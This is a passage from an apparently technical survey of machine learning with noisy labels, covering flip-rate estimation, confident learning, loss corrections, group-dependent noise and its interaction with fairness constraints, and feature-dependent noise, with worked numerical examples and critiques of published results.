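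To recover accuracy when classes are unequal, Liu and Guo multiply the subtracted term by a weight. The right weight is

1 − (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)(2π − 1)/(2π̃ − 1).

With a base rate of 30% and flip rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the recorded base rate is 28% and the weight is 0.45. Computing the weight requires the flip rates, so Liu and Guo instead tune it on held-out data with noisy labels. Tuning it for plain accuracy on these labels leads to the wrong cut-off, as described earlier.

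Liu and Guo trained the same two-layer network with peer loss and with Natarajan's unbiased loss, giving the unbiased loss the true flip rates. They averaged accuracy on clean test labels over eight runs. On the six datasets in their main text, peer loss was more accurate in 25 of 33 settings. On Splice, a set of DNA sequences, with balanced classes, ρ+ = 0.4 and ρ− = 0.2, peer loss reached 90.1%, compared with 83.2% for the unbiased loss and 71.4% for uncorrected training. On the Image dataset, with unbalanced classes and the same flip rates, the unbiased loss did better, reaching 75.5% compared with 67.2% for peer loss. A method that lacks the flip rates can beat one that has them only because the samples are finite, so these results are further evidence that the unbiased loss's variance and negative terms reduce its accuracy.

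### Estimating the rates from noisy labels

Every method except unweighted peer loss needs the flip rates, and most developers don't know them. Developers can estimate them from the noisy data using the relation between η̃ and η. If some patients certainly have the condition and others certainly do not, the lowest value of η̃ is ρ− and the highest is 1 − ρ+. Menon and colleagues proposed this estimate independently of Liu and Tao.

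Patrini and colleagues do the same for many classes. They train a network on the noisy labels and, for each class, find the image with the highest predicted probability of that label. They assume that this image certainly belongs to the class, and use the network's probabilities for every label on that image as the class's row of the transition matrix. For example, if the image chosen for "cat" gets 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", they estimate that annotators record a fifth of cats as dogs.

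One badly fitted example can set the minimum or maximum of a model's output and so distort the estimated flip rates. Menon and colleagues therefore suggest using the 1st and 99th percentiles instead, and Patrini and colleagues mostly used the 97th percentile. The estimates can also be wrong if the model has the wrong form. For example, a logistic regression can't level off at ρ− and 1 − ρ+, so it gives extreme examples outputs close to 0 and 1, which makes the labels appear nearly clean. Menon and colleagues recommend using flexible models and computing the extremes on held-out examples, which don't need labels.

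Classification can tolerate some errors in the flip rates, because the shifted cut-off stays correct as long as the difference ρ+ − ρ− is right, although the risk estimates would be wrong. When Natarajan and colleagues deliberately used rates that were wrong by up to 0.4 on six datasets with equal true flip rates, accuracy mostly stayed close to that obtained with the correct rates, probably partly because some errors cancelled in the difference.

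A poor estimate of the transition matrix can thus produce a good classifier, and the most accurate estimate may not produce the best one. *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (2025) treats accurate estimation and a robust classifier as separate aims in improving T-revision, a method that adjusts an estimated matrix while training the classifier.

### Why noisy labels alone are not enough

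Estimating flip rates from the range of probabilities assumes that, for each class, some examples have a probability of belonging to it that equals 1 or comes arbitrarily close. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with asymmetric label noise*, call the general condition "mutual irreducibility". It means that neither class's feature distribution is a mixture containing some of the other's. Two bell curves with the same spread and different centres satisfy it, because far enough out on either side one class outnumbers the other by any ratio. If one curve is wider, it is higher far out on both sides, so the probability of the narrower class never gets arbitrarily close to 1.

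Without the condition, the recorded data don't determine the noise level, as the example of the two patient groups showed, and are always consistent with no noise at all. Blanchard and colleagues show that the possible pairs of contamination rates α and β fill a four-sided region, with the no-noise solution at one corner. The solution that satisfies mutual irreducibility is at the opposite corner and has the largest total contamination consistent with the data. An estimate that assumes mutual irreducibility is therefore an upper bound on the noise, and it equals the true noise level only if the assumption holds.

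They defend the choice by proving that any recovery rule that meets four requirements must return this corner. The rule must work for every pair of different recorded distributions, treat the classes symmetrically, respond continuously to changes in the noise, and keep returning the same clean distributions when someone adds a little noise to them. This proof makes the corner a reasonable default, but it can't show that a particular dataset has examples whose class is certain, because the labels don't reveal that.

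In the diabetes records, the true flip rates are ρ+ = 0.143 and ρ− = 0.023. Suppose some women have almost no risk, but no combination of age, weight and history early in pregnancy implies a risk above 60%. The highest probability of a positive label is then 0.834 × 0.6 + 0.023 = 0.523. The developer takes this to be 1 − ρ+ and so estimates ρ+ as 0.477, more than three times its true value.

The shifted cut-off becomes 0.27 instead of 0.44, so the model now predicts diabetes for everyone whose true risk is above 30%. This "corrected" model decides wrongly for all women with risks between 30% and 50%, whereas the uncorrected model did so only for those between 50% and 57%. It also inflates every risk estimate by two-thirds, so a woman with a 60% risk appears certain to develop the condition.

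Even when the assumption holds, estimates can converge slowly. Blanchard and colleagues report a "no free lunch" result that no estimator of these proportions converges at a fixed rate for all distributions. The assumption seems safer in their motivating example, in which physicists classify electrical pulses from a detector as neutrons or gamma rays. The physicists can't obtain a pure sample of neutrons because the nuclear reactions that emit neutrons also emit gamma rays, and up to about half of a "neutron" sample may be gamma rays. But it is at least plausible that some pulses have a shape only a neutron could produce.

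Checking a random sample by hand avoids the assumption. If experts re-examined 1,000 of the diabetes files, they would find about 105 true cases on average, and the estimate of ρ+ would have a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. An error of that size would shift the cut-off by about 1.7 points. The same check works for labels written by a language model. The sample has to be drawn from all examples, because checking only the recorded positives measures the contamination rate α instead of a flip rate.

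### Counting with confident learning

*Confident Learning* (2019) counts examples to estimate the joint distribution of true and recorded labels, from which the flip rates can be calculated. The developer trains a model with cross-validation, so each example's predicted probabilities come from a model that never saw its label. Each class's threshold is the average probability the model gives that class over the examples recorded in it. The developer counts an example as truly belonging to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold, and if it reaches the thresholds of several classes, the developer picks the most probable of them. The developer then tabulates the examples by estimated true class and recorded class, and rescales the table to match the number of examples recorded in each class.

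If 500 positive and 500 negative examples have flip rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the recorded labels contain 400 positives, 350 of them real, and 600 negatives, 450 of them real. If the features also determine the true class, a good model gives real positives a 0.7 probability of being recorded as positive, and real negatives 0.1. The threshold for the positive class is the average of these probabilities among recorded positives, 0.625, and only the real positives pass it. The threshold for the negative class, calculated the same way, is 0.75. Only the real negatives pass it, with a 0.9 probability of being recorded as negative. Of the 500 examples counted as positive, 150 have a negative label, so the estimate of ρ+ is 0.3. Of the 500 counted as negative, 50 have a positive label, so the estimate of ρ− is 0.1.

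Thresholds based on each class's average still work when most members of one class are mislabeled. At ρ+ = 0.6, real positives have only a 0.4 probability of being recorded as positive, so a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would find none of them. The threshold for the positive class falls to 0.34, which is low enough to find them.

The table also helps identify individual examples that may be mislabeled, such as the 150 counted as positive but recorded as negative. *Confident Learning* reports label errors found this way in ImageNet, Amazon product reviews and even MNIST, and better accuracy after removing suspected errors before training. The estimate cited earlier, that 3.3% of test labels are wrong, also started from suspected errors of this kind, which people then checked.

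A count can't distinguish a wrong label from a rare but correct one. If a group of patients has a 10% risk, those who fall ill look exactly like mislabelled healthy patients. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match well with the images on which human annotators disagreed.

### How much the corrections recover

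Patrini and colleagues tested correction with known and estimated matrices. They added class-dependent noise to the training labels of several datasets, mostly between classes that people might confuse. In CIFAR-10, they changed some truck labels to automobile, bird to aeroplane and deer to horse, and swapped some cat and dog labels. In CIFAR-100, they changed some labels in each class to the next class in its group of five similar classes. In IMDB, which has two classes of film review, they flipped 40% of the labels in one class and 5% in the other. The table shows accuracy on clean test labels, averaged over five runs for MNIST and IMDB and taken from single runs for the others.

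| Training labels and method | MNIST, 60% flipped | IMDB, 40% and 5% | CIFAR-10, 60% | CIFAR-100, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise, no correction | 97.9 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 68.5 |
| Noise, no correction | 53.0 | 71.4 | 57.6 | 17.1 |
| Backward, true matrix | 93.0 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 36.8 |
| Forward, true matrix | 97.3 | 84.7 | 84.5 | 68.4 |
| Forward, estimated matrix | 64.9 | 84.2 | 74.8 | 15.9 |

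With the true matrix, forward correction removes nearly all of the damage, even on CIFAR-100 with 60% of the labels wrong. With an estimated matrix, it matches this only on IMDB. Estimation fails on CIFAR-100 because 60% of each class flips to the next one. If dolphins flip to otters, the images most likely to be labelled "otter" are dolphins. The estimator then uses a dolphin as its perfect example of an otter and assigns the row for dolphins to otters. Every class gets its neighbour's row, so the correction trains the network to predict the wrong classes. At 20% noise, the perfect examples do belong to their classes, and forward correction with an estimated matrix reached 64.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 63.5% for uncorrected training and 68.1% with the true matrix.

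In these tests, the researchers generated the noise to be class-dependent. Patrini and colleagues also used Clothing1M, a set of a million shop photographs in 14 categories with naturally noisy labels. Some of the photographs also have checked labels, so they could measure the matrix directly instead of estimating it from the outputs of a network trained on noisy labels. A standard 50-layer network reached 68.9% accuracy without correction, 69.1% with backward correction and 69.8% with forward correction. The same network reached 75.2% when trained on only 50,000 clean images, and 80.4% when trained first on the noisy images with forward correction and then on the clean ones. The noisy images therefore helped, but correcting with the matrix added less than one percentage point to training on the noisy labels alone. One likely reason is that no single matrix can describe errors that vary from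 photograph to photograph.

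## Group-dependent noise: unequal errors between groups and their correction

The simplest extension of a single transition matrix is one matrix per group. Suppose two equally large groups of patients, A and B, are alike, so the same features imply the same risk in both. Group A's clinic keeps perfect records, while group B's clinic fails to record 40% of true cases and never records a false one.

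A model trained with group as a feature learns η for A and 0.6η for B, so its threshold on the true risk is 50% in A and 0.5/0.6, or 83%, in B. Without that feature, the model learns the average of the two, 0.8η, and the threshold for everyone is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. This helps B, but the model now misses patients in A with risks between 50% and 62.5% because of omissions at B's clinic. The table assumes that true risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

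| Training | Threshold on true risk, A and B | Error, A and B | True cases found, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 50%, 50% | 25%, 25% | 75%, 75% |
| Noisy labels, model sees the group | 50%, 83% | 25%, 36% | 75%, 31% |
| Noisy labels, group removed | 62.5%, 62.5% | 27%, 27% | 61%, 61% |

Removing the group works this well only if the other features don't help predict it. If 90% of the people with some set of features belong to B, the model learns 0.64η for them and the threshold is 78%. If only 10% belong to B, the threshold is 52%.

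Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, found this pattern in real datasets. They relabelled a share of the disadvantaged group's positives as negative, trained models without the group as a feature, and tested them on unaltered labels. They also used AUC to measure how well the other features predicted the group. The table shows the gap between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups in true positive rate, which is the share of actual positives that a model classifies as positive.

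| Dataset and disadvantaged group | AUC for predicting the group | Gap, no flips | Gap, 20% flipped | Gap, all flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), women | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| NIH chest X-rays, women | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), African Americans | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables (employment), ethnic minorities | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

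In Folktables, the gap stayed small partly because the advantaged group's true positive rate also fell, as group A's does in the example. When Ceccon and colleagues deleted the features most correlated with group membership, one at a time, the label flips widened the gap less.

Ceccon and colleagues also compared mislabelling with underrepresentation. Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group from the training data, without changing any labels, barely changed the gaps. In six of eight comparisons with 20% of the group's positive labels flipped, the gap was smaller when the group was left out of training altogether than when it was included. They conclude that adding badly labelled data about a group can do its members more harm than good. The evidence for this conclusion is thin, since the difference exceeded its standard deviation in only one of those six comparisons.

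### Scores that mean different things in each group

If group B instead has 30% uniform noise, a model that takes the group as an input learns 0.4η + 0.3 for B, which leaves every best decision unchanged. But a patient in B with a true risk of 90% gets a score of 0.66, while a patient in A with a true risk of 70% gets 0.70. A hospital that offers treatment to its highest-scoring patients would put the patient from A first.

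A programme that admits patients scoring above 0.75 would admit nobody from B, because B's scores all lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The correction described earlier, subtracting 0.3 from B's scores and dividing by 0.4, makes them comparable with A's. Removing the group from the features also makes the scores comparable, but it biases them in both groups. For example, a true risk of 90% gets a score of 0.78.

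### What a fairness constraint measures on wrong labels

Developers concerned about such gaps often train a model under a fairness constraint. *Equal opportunity* requires the same true positive rate (TPR) in every group. *Equal odds* also requires the same false positive rate (FPR). *Demographic parity* requires the model to classify the same share of each group as positive, whatever their labels. The first two depend on labels, so a developer who has only recorded labels can check them only against those labels.

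Let T be the share of a group's recorded positives that the model classifies as positive, and F the same share for its recorded negatives. If flips depend only on class and group, the mixtures derived earlier for balanced error hold within each group, with its own contamination rates α and β:

T = (1 − α)TPR + αFPR and F = βTPR + (1 − β)FPR.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, state this relation for several kinds of biased data. Solving the two equations gives

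TPR = T + α(T − F)/(1 − α − β)

FPR = F − β(T − F)/(1 − α − β).

For any model that does better than chance, the true rates are at least as far apart as the recorded ones. How much further depends on α and β, so two groups with the same T and F can have very different true rates. Suppose the classes are balanced, A's labels are clean, B has 30% uniform noise, and a model has T = 0.7 and F = 0.3 in both groups. It satisfies equal odds on the recorded labels. In A, it finds 70% of actual positives and wrongly flags 30% of negatives, but in B, where α = β = 0.3, it makes no mistakes.

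Training under the constraint can produce this kind of gap. Suppose the features determine the class, so a perfect model exists. Its recorded true positive rate is 1 in A and only 0.7 in B, so the constraint rules it out. The developer's software can close the gap by making the model miss 30% of A's positives, which adds 15 points to A's recorded error, or by making it classify all of B's negatives as positive, which adds 20 points to B's. The first option adds less error, so the constraint makes predictions worse for A, the group whose labels were right.

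### Wang, Liu and Levy's experiments

Wang and colleagues made this argument earlier, in the paper that introduced group-dependent noise. In one of their two small examples, 70% of group B's true negatives carry a positive label and group A's labels are clean. The classifier they present satisfies equal opportunity on the recorded labels but is right for only half of group A, although a perfect classifier exists. They mistakenly call it the best classifier under the constraint. It disagrees with 250 of the 500 recorded labels, while classifying everyone as positive also satisfies the constraint and disagrees with only 110. But that classifier is also right for only half of group A, so the constraint still does harm.

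In the other example, a quarter of B's labels are wrong. The best classifier under the constraint finds half of the recorded positives in each group, but it finds two-thirds of the true positives in B and half in A. The exact relation gives the same result for B, where α and β are both 0.25, T is 0.5 and F is 1/6, so TPR = 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.333/0.5, or 0.667.

They also prove that if the groups are identical except that one has clean labels and the other has uniform noise, enforcing equal opportunity on the recorded labels leaves a classifier unable to tell positives from negatives. This follows from the mixture equations if the classifier treats the groups alike. The recorded true positive rate is TPR for A and TPR − α(TPR − FPR) for B, and these are equal only if TPR = FPR. A classifier that uses the group can avoid this by being less accurate on A, as in the example above.

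Wang and colleagues tested whether the harm occurs in practice using Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They flipped 30% of women's labels at random, left men's labels unchanged, and trained one classifier with no fairness constraint and one constrained to satisfy equal opportunity.

| | Unconstrained | Equal opportunity on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
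| True positive rate, women | 97.1% | 96.4% |
| True positive rate, men | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| False positive rate, women | 53.4% | 78.1% |
| False positive rate, men | 46.8% | 84.3% |
| Accuracy, women | 91.6% | 88.3% |
| Accuracy, men | 80.4% | 73.0% |

The accuracies fit these rates only if about 69% of men and 89% of women are positives, so the positive class must be the lower earners. The constrained classifier's 73.0% accuracy on men is little better than the 69% from classifying every man as a lower earner.

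It is less clear that the theorem explains the drop. Because 89% of women are truly positive, only about 5% of women's recorded positives are wrong even after 30% of all labels flip. By the mixture equation, the unconstrained classifier's true positive rate for women would be 94.9% on the recorded labels, against 97.1% on the true labels. That is a small distortion to cause a loss of more than seven points for men. Wang and colleagues do not report results for the same constraint on clean labels, which would separate the effect of the noise from that of the constraint. The closest comparison is a classifier trained on clean labels under the stricter equal-odds constraint. It was right for 83.8% of people, compared with roughly 78% for the constrained classifier in the table, so a constraint on clean labels need not reduce accuracy much.

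### An error in their correction

To repair the constraints, Wang and colleagues need a formula that turns recorded rates into true ones. Their Lemma 1, with flip rates ρ+ and ρ− for each group, is

TPR = (1 − ρ+)T + ρ+F and FPR = ρ−T + (1 − ρ−)F.

The proof splits a group's true positives into those with correct and those with wrong labels. It then replaces the chance that the model classifies a correctly labelled true positive as positive with T, the same chance for all recorded positives. This assumes that predictions are independent of the true label once the recorded label is known. Wang and colleagues justify this by saying that the model learned only from recorded labels. But the model predicts from the features, which carry information about the true class that the recorded label lacks. A patient whose file wrongly shows no diabetes still has the weight and family history of a patient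 with diabetes. Group-dependent noise instead makes predictions independent of the recorded label once the true class and the group are known.

For a perfect classifier with balanced classes and 30% of labels flipped, T is 0.7 and F is 0.3, so the lemma gives a true positive rate of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, when the correct value is 1. Noise brings the two recorded rates closer together, and the lemma brings them closer still instead of moving them apart. The lemma also contradicts the paper's second example, where it gives 0.42 for group B instead of two-thirds. The published 2021 conference version contains the lemma and its proof unchanged, and the preprint by Wang and colleagues uses the same step to prove the theorem about identical groups.

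Two of their other results rest on the lemma. One says that if a model satisfies equal odds on the recorded labels, the true gap in TPR between two groups is (T − F) times the difference in their ρ+. In the example with T = 0.7 and F = 0.3, this gives a gap of 12 points with B worse off, but the true gap is 30 points with B better off. The qualitative conclusion that equal recorded rates can hide unequal true rates is still correct, and later papers such as *GFLC* cite it.

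According to the other result, equal odds on recorded labels guarantees equal true positive rates if the flip rates are the same in every group. The guarantee fails if the groups have different base rates, because α and β then differ between groups even when the flip rates match. For example, if every label has a 10% chance of flipping, and half of A but only a tenth of B is truly positive, then α is 0.1 in A and 0.5 in B. A model with T = 0.5 and F = 0.1 in both groups then finds 55% of the truly positive cases in A and 91% in B.

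A valid correction would use each group's own α and β in the exact relation. Experts could estimate these values directly by rechecking separate samples of the recorded positives and negatives in each group.

### Group-wise losses and how well they did

Wang and colleagues combined their constraints with two corrected losses, neither of which depends on the lemma. One is Natarajan and colleagues' unbiased loss, with each person's loss calculated from the flip rates of their group. The other is *group-weighted peer loss*. Flips shrink peer loss by the factor 1 − ρ+ − ρ−, so a group with 30% uniform noise would count 0.4 times as much as an equally large group with clean labels. Dividing each person's peer loss by their group's factor restores equal weight, and requires one number per group instead of two flip rates. Ordinary peer loss is sure to favour the most accurate classifier only if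 the classes are balanced, and the group-weighted version requires that balance within every group.

The corrected constraints need more caution. The version for the unbiased loss uses Lemma 1, and the version for peer loss uses a formula derived from it. Both give 0.58 for the perfect classifier above. If A has clean labels, a model that is perfect in both groups would therefore look unfair by 42 points, more than the 30 points under the uncorrected constraint.

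To test the methods, Wang and colleagues flipped training labels in five datasets at rates that differed by class and group. In Adult, for example, they flipped 15% of women's positive labels and 45% of their negative labels, compared with 55% and 35% for men. They trained logistic regressions under equal odds, estimated the flip rates by applying confident learning within each group, and tested on unaltered labels. Each cell of the table shows accuracy in per cent, then the largest gap between groups in true positive or false positive rate, in percentage points.

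| Dataset (number of groups) | Clean labels | Noisy, no correction | Unbiased loss, true rates | Unbiased loss, estimated rates | Group peer loss, true rates | Group peer loss, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (2) | 83.8, 0.5 | 76.1, 8.4 | 81.2, 1.5 | 76.0, 1.4 | 77.0, 1.2 | 75.1, 1.7 |
| Arrests (2) | 65.2, 2.3 | 60.7, 3.0 | 61.7, 0.5 | 62.3, 0.4 | 63.8, 1.8 | 65.3, 1.1 |
| Arrests (4) | 66.0, 5.9 | 53.7, 12.9 | 65.7, 0.9 | 58.8, 2.5 | 60.3, 1.4 | 57.6, 1.4 |
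| Violent crime (4) | 60.2, 0.4 | 52.2, 7.2 | 53.1, 4.8 | 55.4, 7.8 | 55.6, 2.1 | 52.7, 0.7 |
| German credit (2) | 74.5, 0.7 | 70.5, 2.7 | 68.5, 11.8 | 71.5, 11.1 | 70.0, 0.0 | 70.5, 1.6 |
| Law school (2) | 90.7, 0.6 | 90.2, 2.7 | 90.3, 0.4 | 89.9, 2.0 | 90.3, 0.0 | 90.3, 0.6 |

Most gaps shrink, but a classifier can have a small gap without predicting well. One that predicts the majority class for everyone has no gap, and by the class shares that Ceccon and colleagues list, it would be right for about 75% of people in Adult and 70% in German credit. Group peer loss scored 75.1% on Adult with estimated rates and exactly 70.0% on German credit with true rates, so at least some of the fairness probably comes from classifiers that hardly distinguish between people. The arrest data give the best evidence that the corrected losses work, because accuracy there rose well above the uncorrected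 result and the gap fell below that of a model trained on clean labels.

Wang and colleagues added uniform noise to only the women's labels in the Adult dataset, and accuracy was about the same with or without a correction. At flip rates from 10% to 40%, the gap between men and women was 1.2 to 3.1 points with peer loss, against 3.8 to 7.2 points without correction. The unbiased loss widened the gap at 10% noise, to 5.2 points from 3.9 without correction.

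Correcting labels that need no correction can also lower accuracy and widen the gap. On Adult with no added noise, the unbiased loss with estimated rates cut accuracy from 83.8% to 77.0% and raised the gap from 0.5 to 3.5 points. Peer loss cut accuracy to 81.2% and raised the gap to 3.8 points. Wang and colleagues warn against using their methods simply to make an existing model look fairer.

### When a fairness constraint helps

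By contrast, Blum and Stangl (2019) show in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness constraint on biased labels can make a model more accurate. In their basic case of label bias, annotators label some of group B's positives as negative but never label negatives as positive. α is then zero, so the correction term in the exact relation disappears and T equals TPR. Equal opportunity on the recorded labels is therefore equivalent to equal opportunity on the clean labels, as Sharma and Deshpande also prove.

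Suppose half of each group is high-risk, with an 80% chance of the condition, and the other half is low-risk, with a 20% chance. The features show who is high-risk. If B's clinic misses 40% of true cases, only 48% of its high-risk patients have a positive record, so an unconstrained model predicts that everyone in B is healthy. Its true error in B is 50%, compared with 20% for the best classifier.

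On the recorded labels of group B, predicting "healthy" for everyone has an error of 30%, slightly lower than the best classifier's 32%. Under the constraint, a model that finds no recorded positives in B must also find none in A, which would raise A's error from 20% to 50%. This 30-point increase in A outweighs the two-point reduction in B, so the constrained model with the lowest recorded error is the best classifier for both groups, and finding it doesn't require knowing how many cases the clinic missed.

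Let r be B's share of the population, ν the share of its positives that annotators miss, and e the chance that a person's true label differs from the best prediction (20% here). For missed positives, Blum and Stangl's exact condition simplifies to

(1 − e)(1 − rν) > 1/2.

Here the left side is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If B makes up a third of the population or less, and e is below a quarter, the condition holds however many of B's positives are missing. The condition is equivalent to the threshold 0.5/(1 − rν), 62.5% here, being below the risk of the high-risk patients. With risks spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in the opening example, equal opportunity would set both groups' thresholds at 62.5%, which helps B and harms A, just as removing the group did. Full recovery requires a gap in the risks that contains the shared threshold.

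The theorem also assumes that both groups have the same base rate. Sharma and Deshpande relax other assumptions. They let e vary between people as long as it stays below a fixed limit under one half. For arbitrary risks, they let the model decline to classify people whose risk is close to 50%, and they prove recovery for everyone it does classify.

Equal odds fails even when the only errors are missed positives. B's recorded negatives include the 40% of true cases that its clinic missed. A good classifier predicts the condition for most of them, so its recorded false positive rate is higher in B than in A. Blum and Stangl say that demographic parity fails too, which is true of their other kind of bias, where positives disappear from the dataset. If annotators only relabel people, the best classifier still classifies the same share of each group as positive, and Sharma and Deshpande's condition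 for demographic parity reduces to the inequality above.

Blum and Stangl instead give B's recorded positives more weight, until the ratio of positives to negatives matches A's. In the example, 30% of B's records are positive against 50% of A's, so the weight is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. This works for missed positives, but it can fail when B's data is missing both labels and people. The choice of constraint therefore depends on whether B's recorded positives are genuine, which checking a few hundred of them would show.

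### Correcting the labels themselves

Some researchers change suspicious labels before training. In *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023), Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues added group-dependent noise to standard datasets and compared six correction methods designed for accuracy, not fairness. A method that relabels each example using the most common labels in its clusters reduced discrimination most but lowered accuracy. A hybrid method, which relabels a doubtful example only when two very different models agree on its class, gave the best compromise between fairness and accuracy.

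*Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) builds fairness into label correction. The method trains many classifiers on the noisy labels and ranks the examples whose label most of them reject, starting with the clearest disagreements. It then flips a label only if this brings the groups' shares of positives closer together. The researchers tested it on a bank-account fraud dataset in which about 1% of applications are fraudulent. They shuffled the applicants' age group so that the two groups were alike, then added label noise only to the older group.

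Flipping 20% of the older group's negatives left about 90% of all labels correct. The new method raised this to 92.4%, while an older fairness method called massaging gave 89.9% and the original method without the fairness rule gave 81.3%. The new method also turned 3.8% of the younger group's correct negatives into positives. When 20% of the older group's positives were flipped instead, 19.4% of that group's positives were still wrong after correction, and 6.4% of the younger group's correct positives had become negatives. The method recovered almost none of the missed positives that motivate much of this work, though it made models' predictions more equal between groups.

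In crowdsourced data, several people label each item, so developers can also correct for group differences when they combine the answers. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) cites 2023 experiments in which applying a fairness constraint only to the classifier, after ordinary label aggregation, was not enough. Its algorithm, FairCrowd, adjusts the output of any aggregation rule until the groups' shares of positive labels differ by no more than a chosen amount.

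Finding the errors without clean labels is harder. Ceccon and colleagues propose comparing how well a model separates recorded positives from recorded negatives in each group, as measured by AUC. Noise lowers a group's AUC, but so do features that predict the group's outcomes poorly, so a low AUC alone does not identify the cause. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) addresses a related problem in models that outline objects in images, such as organs in medical scans. It treats the bias as a group-dependent distortion of shape and proposes ways to measure its direction. The direction matters because a model can learn a consistent error. Random slips at the edge of an organ largely cancel, but outlines that are always too small for one group teach the model to draw them too small.

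Demographic parity can be measured without correct labels, which makes it attractive for both FairCrowd and Fair-OBNC. But using it assumes that the groups' true shares of positives are equal or nearly equal. If they are not, a method that equalises the recorded shares makes some correct labels wrong.

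## Feature-dependent noise: how the decision boundary moves

Feature-dependent label noise varies with the input. For example, a radiologist may mislabel 30% of blurred scans but only 2% of sharp ones, and may miss small tumours far more often than large ones. Such noise can leave the best prediction for every input unchanged, even when many labels are wrong. But with only 10% of all labels wrong, it can also make the best classifier for the recorded labels wrong about a whole region of easy examples.

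### Equal flip rates for both classes

Suppose that true positives and true negatives with the same features x have the same flip rate ρ(x). The two-class equation then becomes

η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ(x))(η(x) − 1/2).

Wherever ρ(x) is below 1/2, the first factor is positive, so η̃ and η lie on the same side of 1/2. The noise therefore leaves the best decision unchanged at every such x, which agrees with the immunity theorem described earlier.

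Cut-offs other than 1/2 shift by an amount that depends on x. In their work on instance-dependent corruption, Menon and colleagues show that η exceeds a cut-off t exactly where η̃ exceeds t + ρ(x)(1 − 2t). Suppose a clinic wants to follow up every patient with a risk above 10%. With the radiologist's error rates, the right cut-off on the recorded probability is 0.12 for a sharp scan and 0.34 for a blurred one, so the clinic would have to know the flip rate of each scan. Balanced error is no longer immune to the noise either, because its threshold is the base rate, which is rarely 1/2.

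### A restricted model discounts the noisy regions

An unrestricted model can set its output separately at every x, but a linear model has to accept mistakes in some places to avoid them in others. A wrong prediction at x disagrees with the recorded label with probability 1 − ρ(x), and a right one with probability ρ(x), so each mistake adds 1 − 2ρ(x) to the expected error against the recorded labels. Manwani and Sastry write this error, for any classifier, as the average over all x of ρ(x) plus a second term, which is 1 − 2ρ(x) where the classifier is wrong and zero where it is right. At a flip rate of 40%, a mistake counts a fifth as much as it would with clean labels.

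Suppose 100 patients visit a thyroid clinic. Too little thyroid hormone makes 25 of them ill, and too much makes 40 ill. The other 35 have normal levels and are healthy. A linear model that uses only the hormone level has a single cut-off, so it can't separate both extremes from the middle. Its best rule predicts illness above the normal range, which misclassifies the 25 patients with too little hormone. Now suppose the flip rate is 40% for patients with normal levels and zero for everyone else.

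| Rule | True mistakes | Expected recorded mistakes | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill only above the normal range | 25 | 39 | 95 |
| Everyone ill | 35 | 21 | 105 |

On the recorded labels, the worse rule looks far better, because all its mistakes fall on the patients with noisy records. A model that could treat the three ranges separately would still classify every patient correctly, since 60% of the records in the middle range are correct.

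The last column shows Menon and colleagues' correction, which weights each record by 1/(1 − 2ρ(x)). The weighted error on the recorded labels then equals the true error plus a constant. Here the middle patients get a weight of 5, and the difference between the two rules returns to the true 10 mistakes. This equality requires a symmetric loss, such as the 0–1 or unhinged loss. Computing the weights requires knowing ρ(x), and they grow without limit as ρ(x) approaches one half.

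Menon and colleagues use the same weights to bound a classifier's excess true error. If its recorded error exceeds the lowest possible by some amount, its true error exceeds the lowest possible by at most that amount times 1/(1 − 2ρmax), where ρmax is the highest flip rate. Calling everyone ill gives 7 more recorded mistakes than the unrestricted best rule and 35 more true ones, which is exactly the factor of 5. A method flexible enough to approach the lowest possible recorded error therefore also approaches the lowest true error.

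Manwani and Sastry construct a similar failure with 16 points that a curved boundary separates perfectly. The best straight line misclassifies 2 of them. Flip rates of 40% at three points and 12.5% at a fourth make a line that misclassifies 4 points look better on the recorded labels.

### When the 0–1 loss tolerates uneven noise

Manwani and Sastry also prove that such failures cannot happen if some classifier available to the learner makes no mistakes on the clean labels and every flip rate is below one half. Each mistake adds a positive amount to the average of ρ(x), and the perfect classifier makes none. The flip rates may also differ between classes, because each x has only one true class when a perfect classifier exists.

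They argue that this condition is less strict than it looks, because one can define the ideal labels as the predictions of the accuracy-optimal classifier and count any overlap between the classes as noise. A perfect classifier then always exists, but the learner must still be able to represent it, and the linear model at the thyroid clinic cannot.

The guarantee does not extend to the squared loss. Manwani and Sastry place 36 points evenly around a circle, with positives in the upper half and negatives in the lower half. With clean labels, a linear model trained with the squared loss finds the horizontal line between them. Flipping the labels of 12 points, in two opposite arcs, with probability 40% tilts the line by 19 degrees and puts 4 points on the wrong side. Uniform noise would shrink all the weights by the same factor, but this noise reduces the influence of only those 12 points, by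 80%, which changes the direction of the line.

### When the best decision changes

If the two classes have different flip rates at x, the relation gains a second term:

η̃ − 1/2 = (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)(η − 1/2) + (ρ− − ρ+)/2,

where both rates may vary with x. The best decision changes when the second term outweighs the first and has the opposite sign. Near the boundary a small difference between the rates is enough. At a true risk of 55%, missing one positive in ten lowers the recorded probability to 0.495. If every example at x is truly positive, the decision changes only if more than half of the labels there are wrong. Equal rates above one half also reverse the decision, at every risk except exactly 50%.

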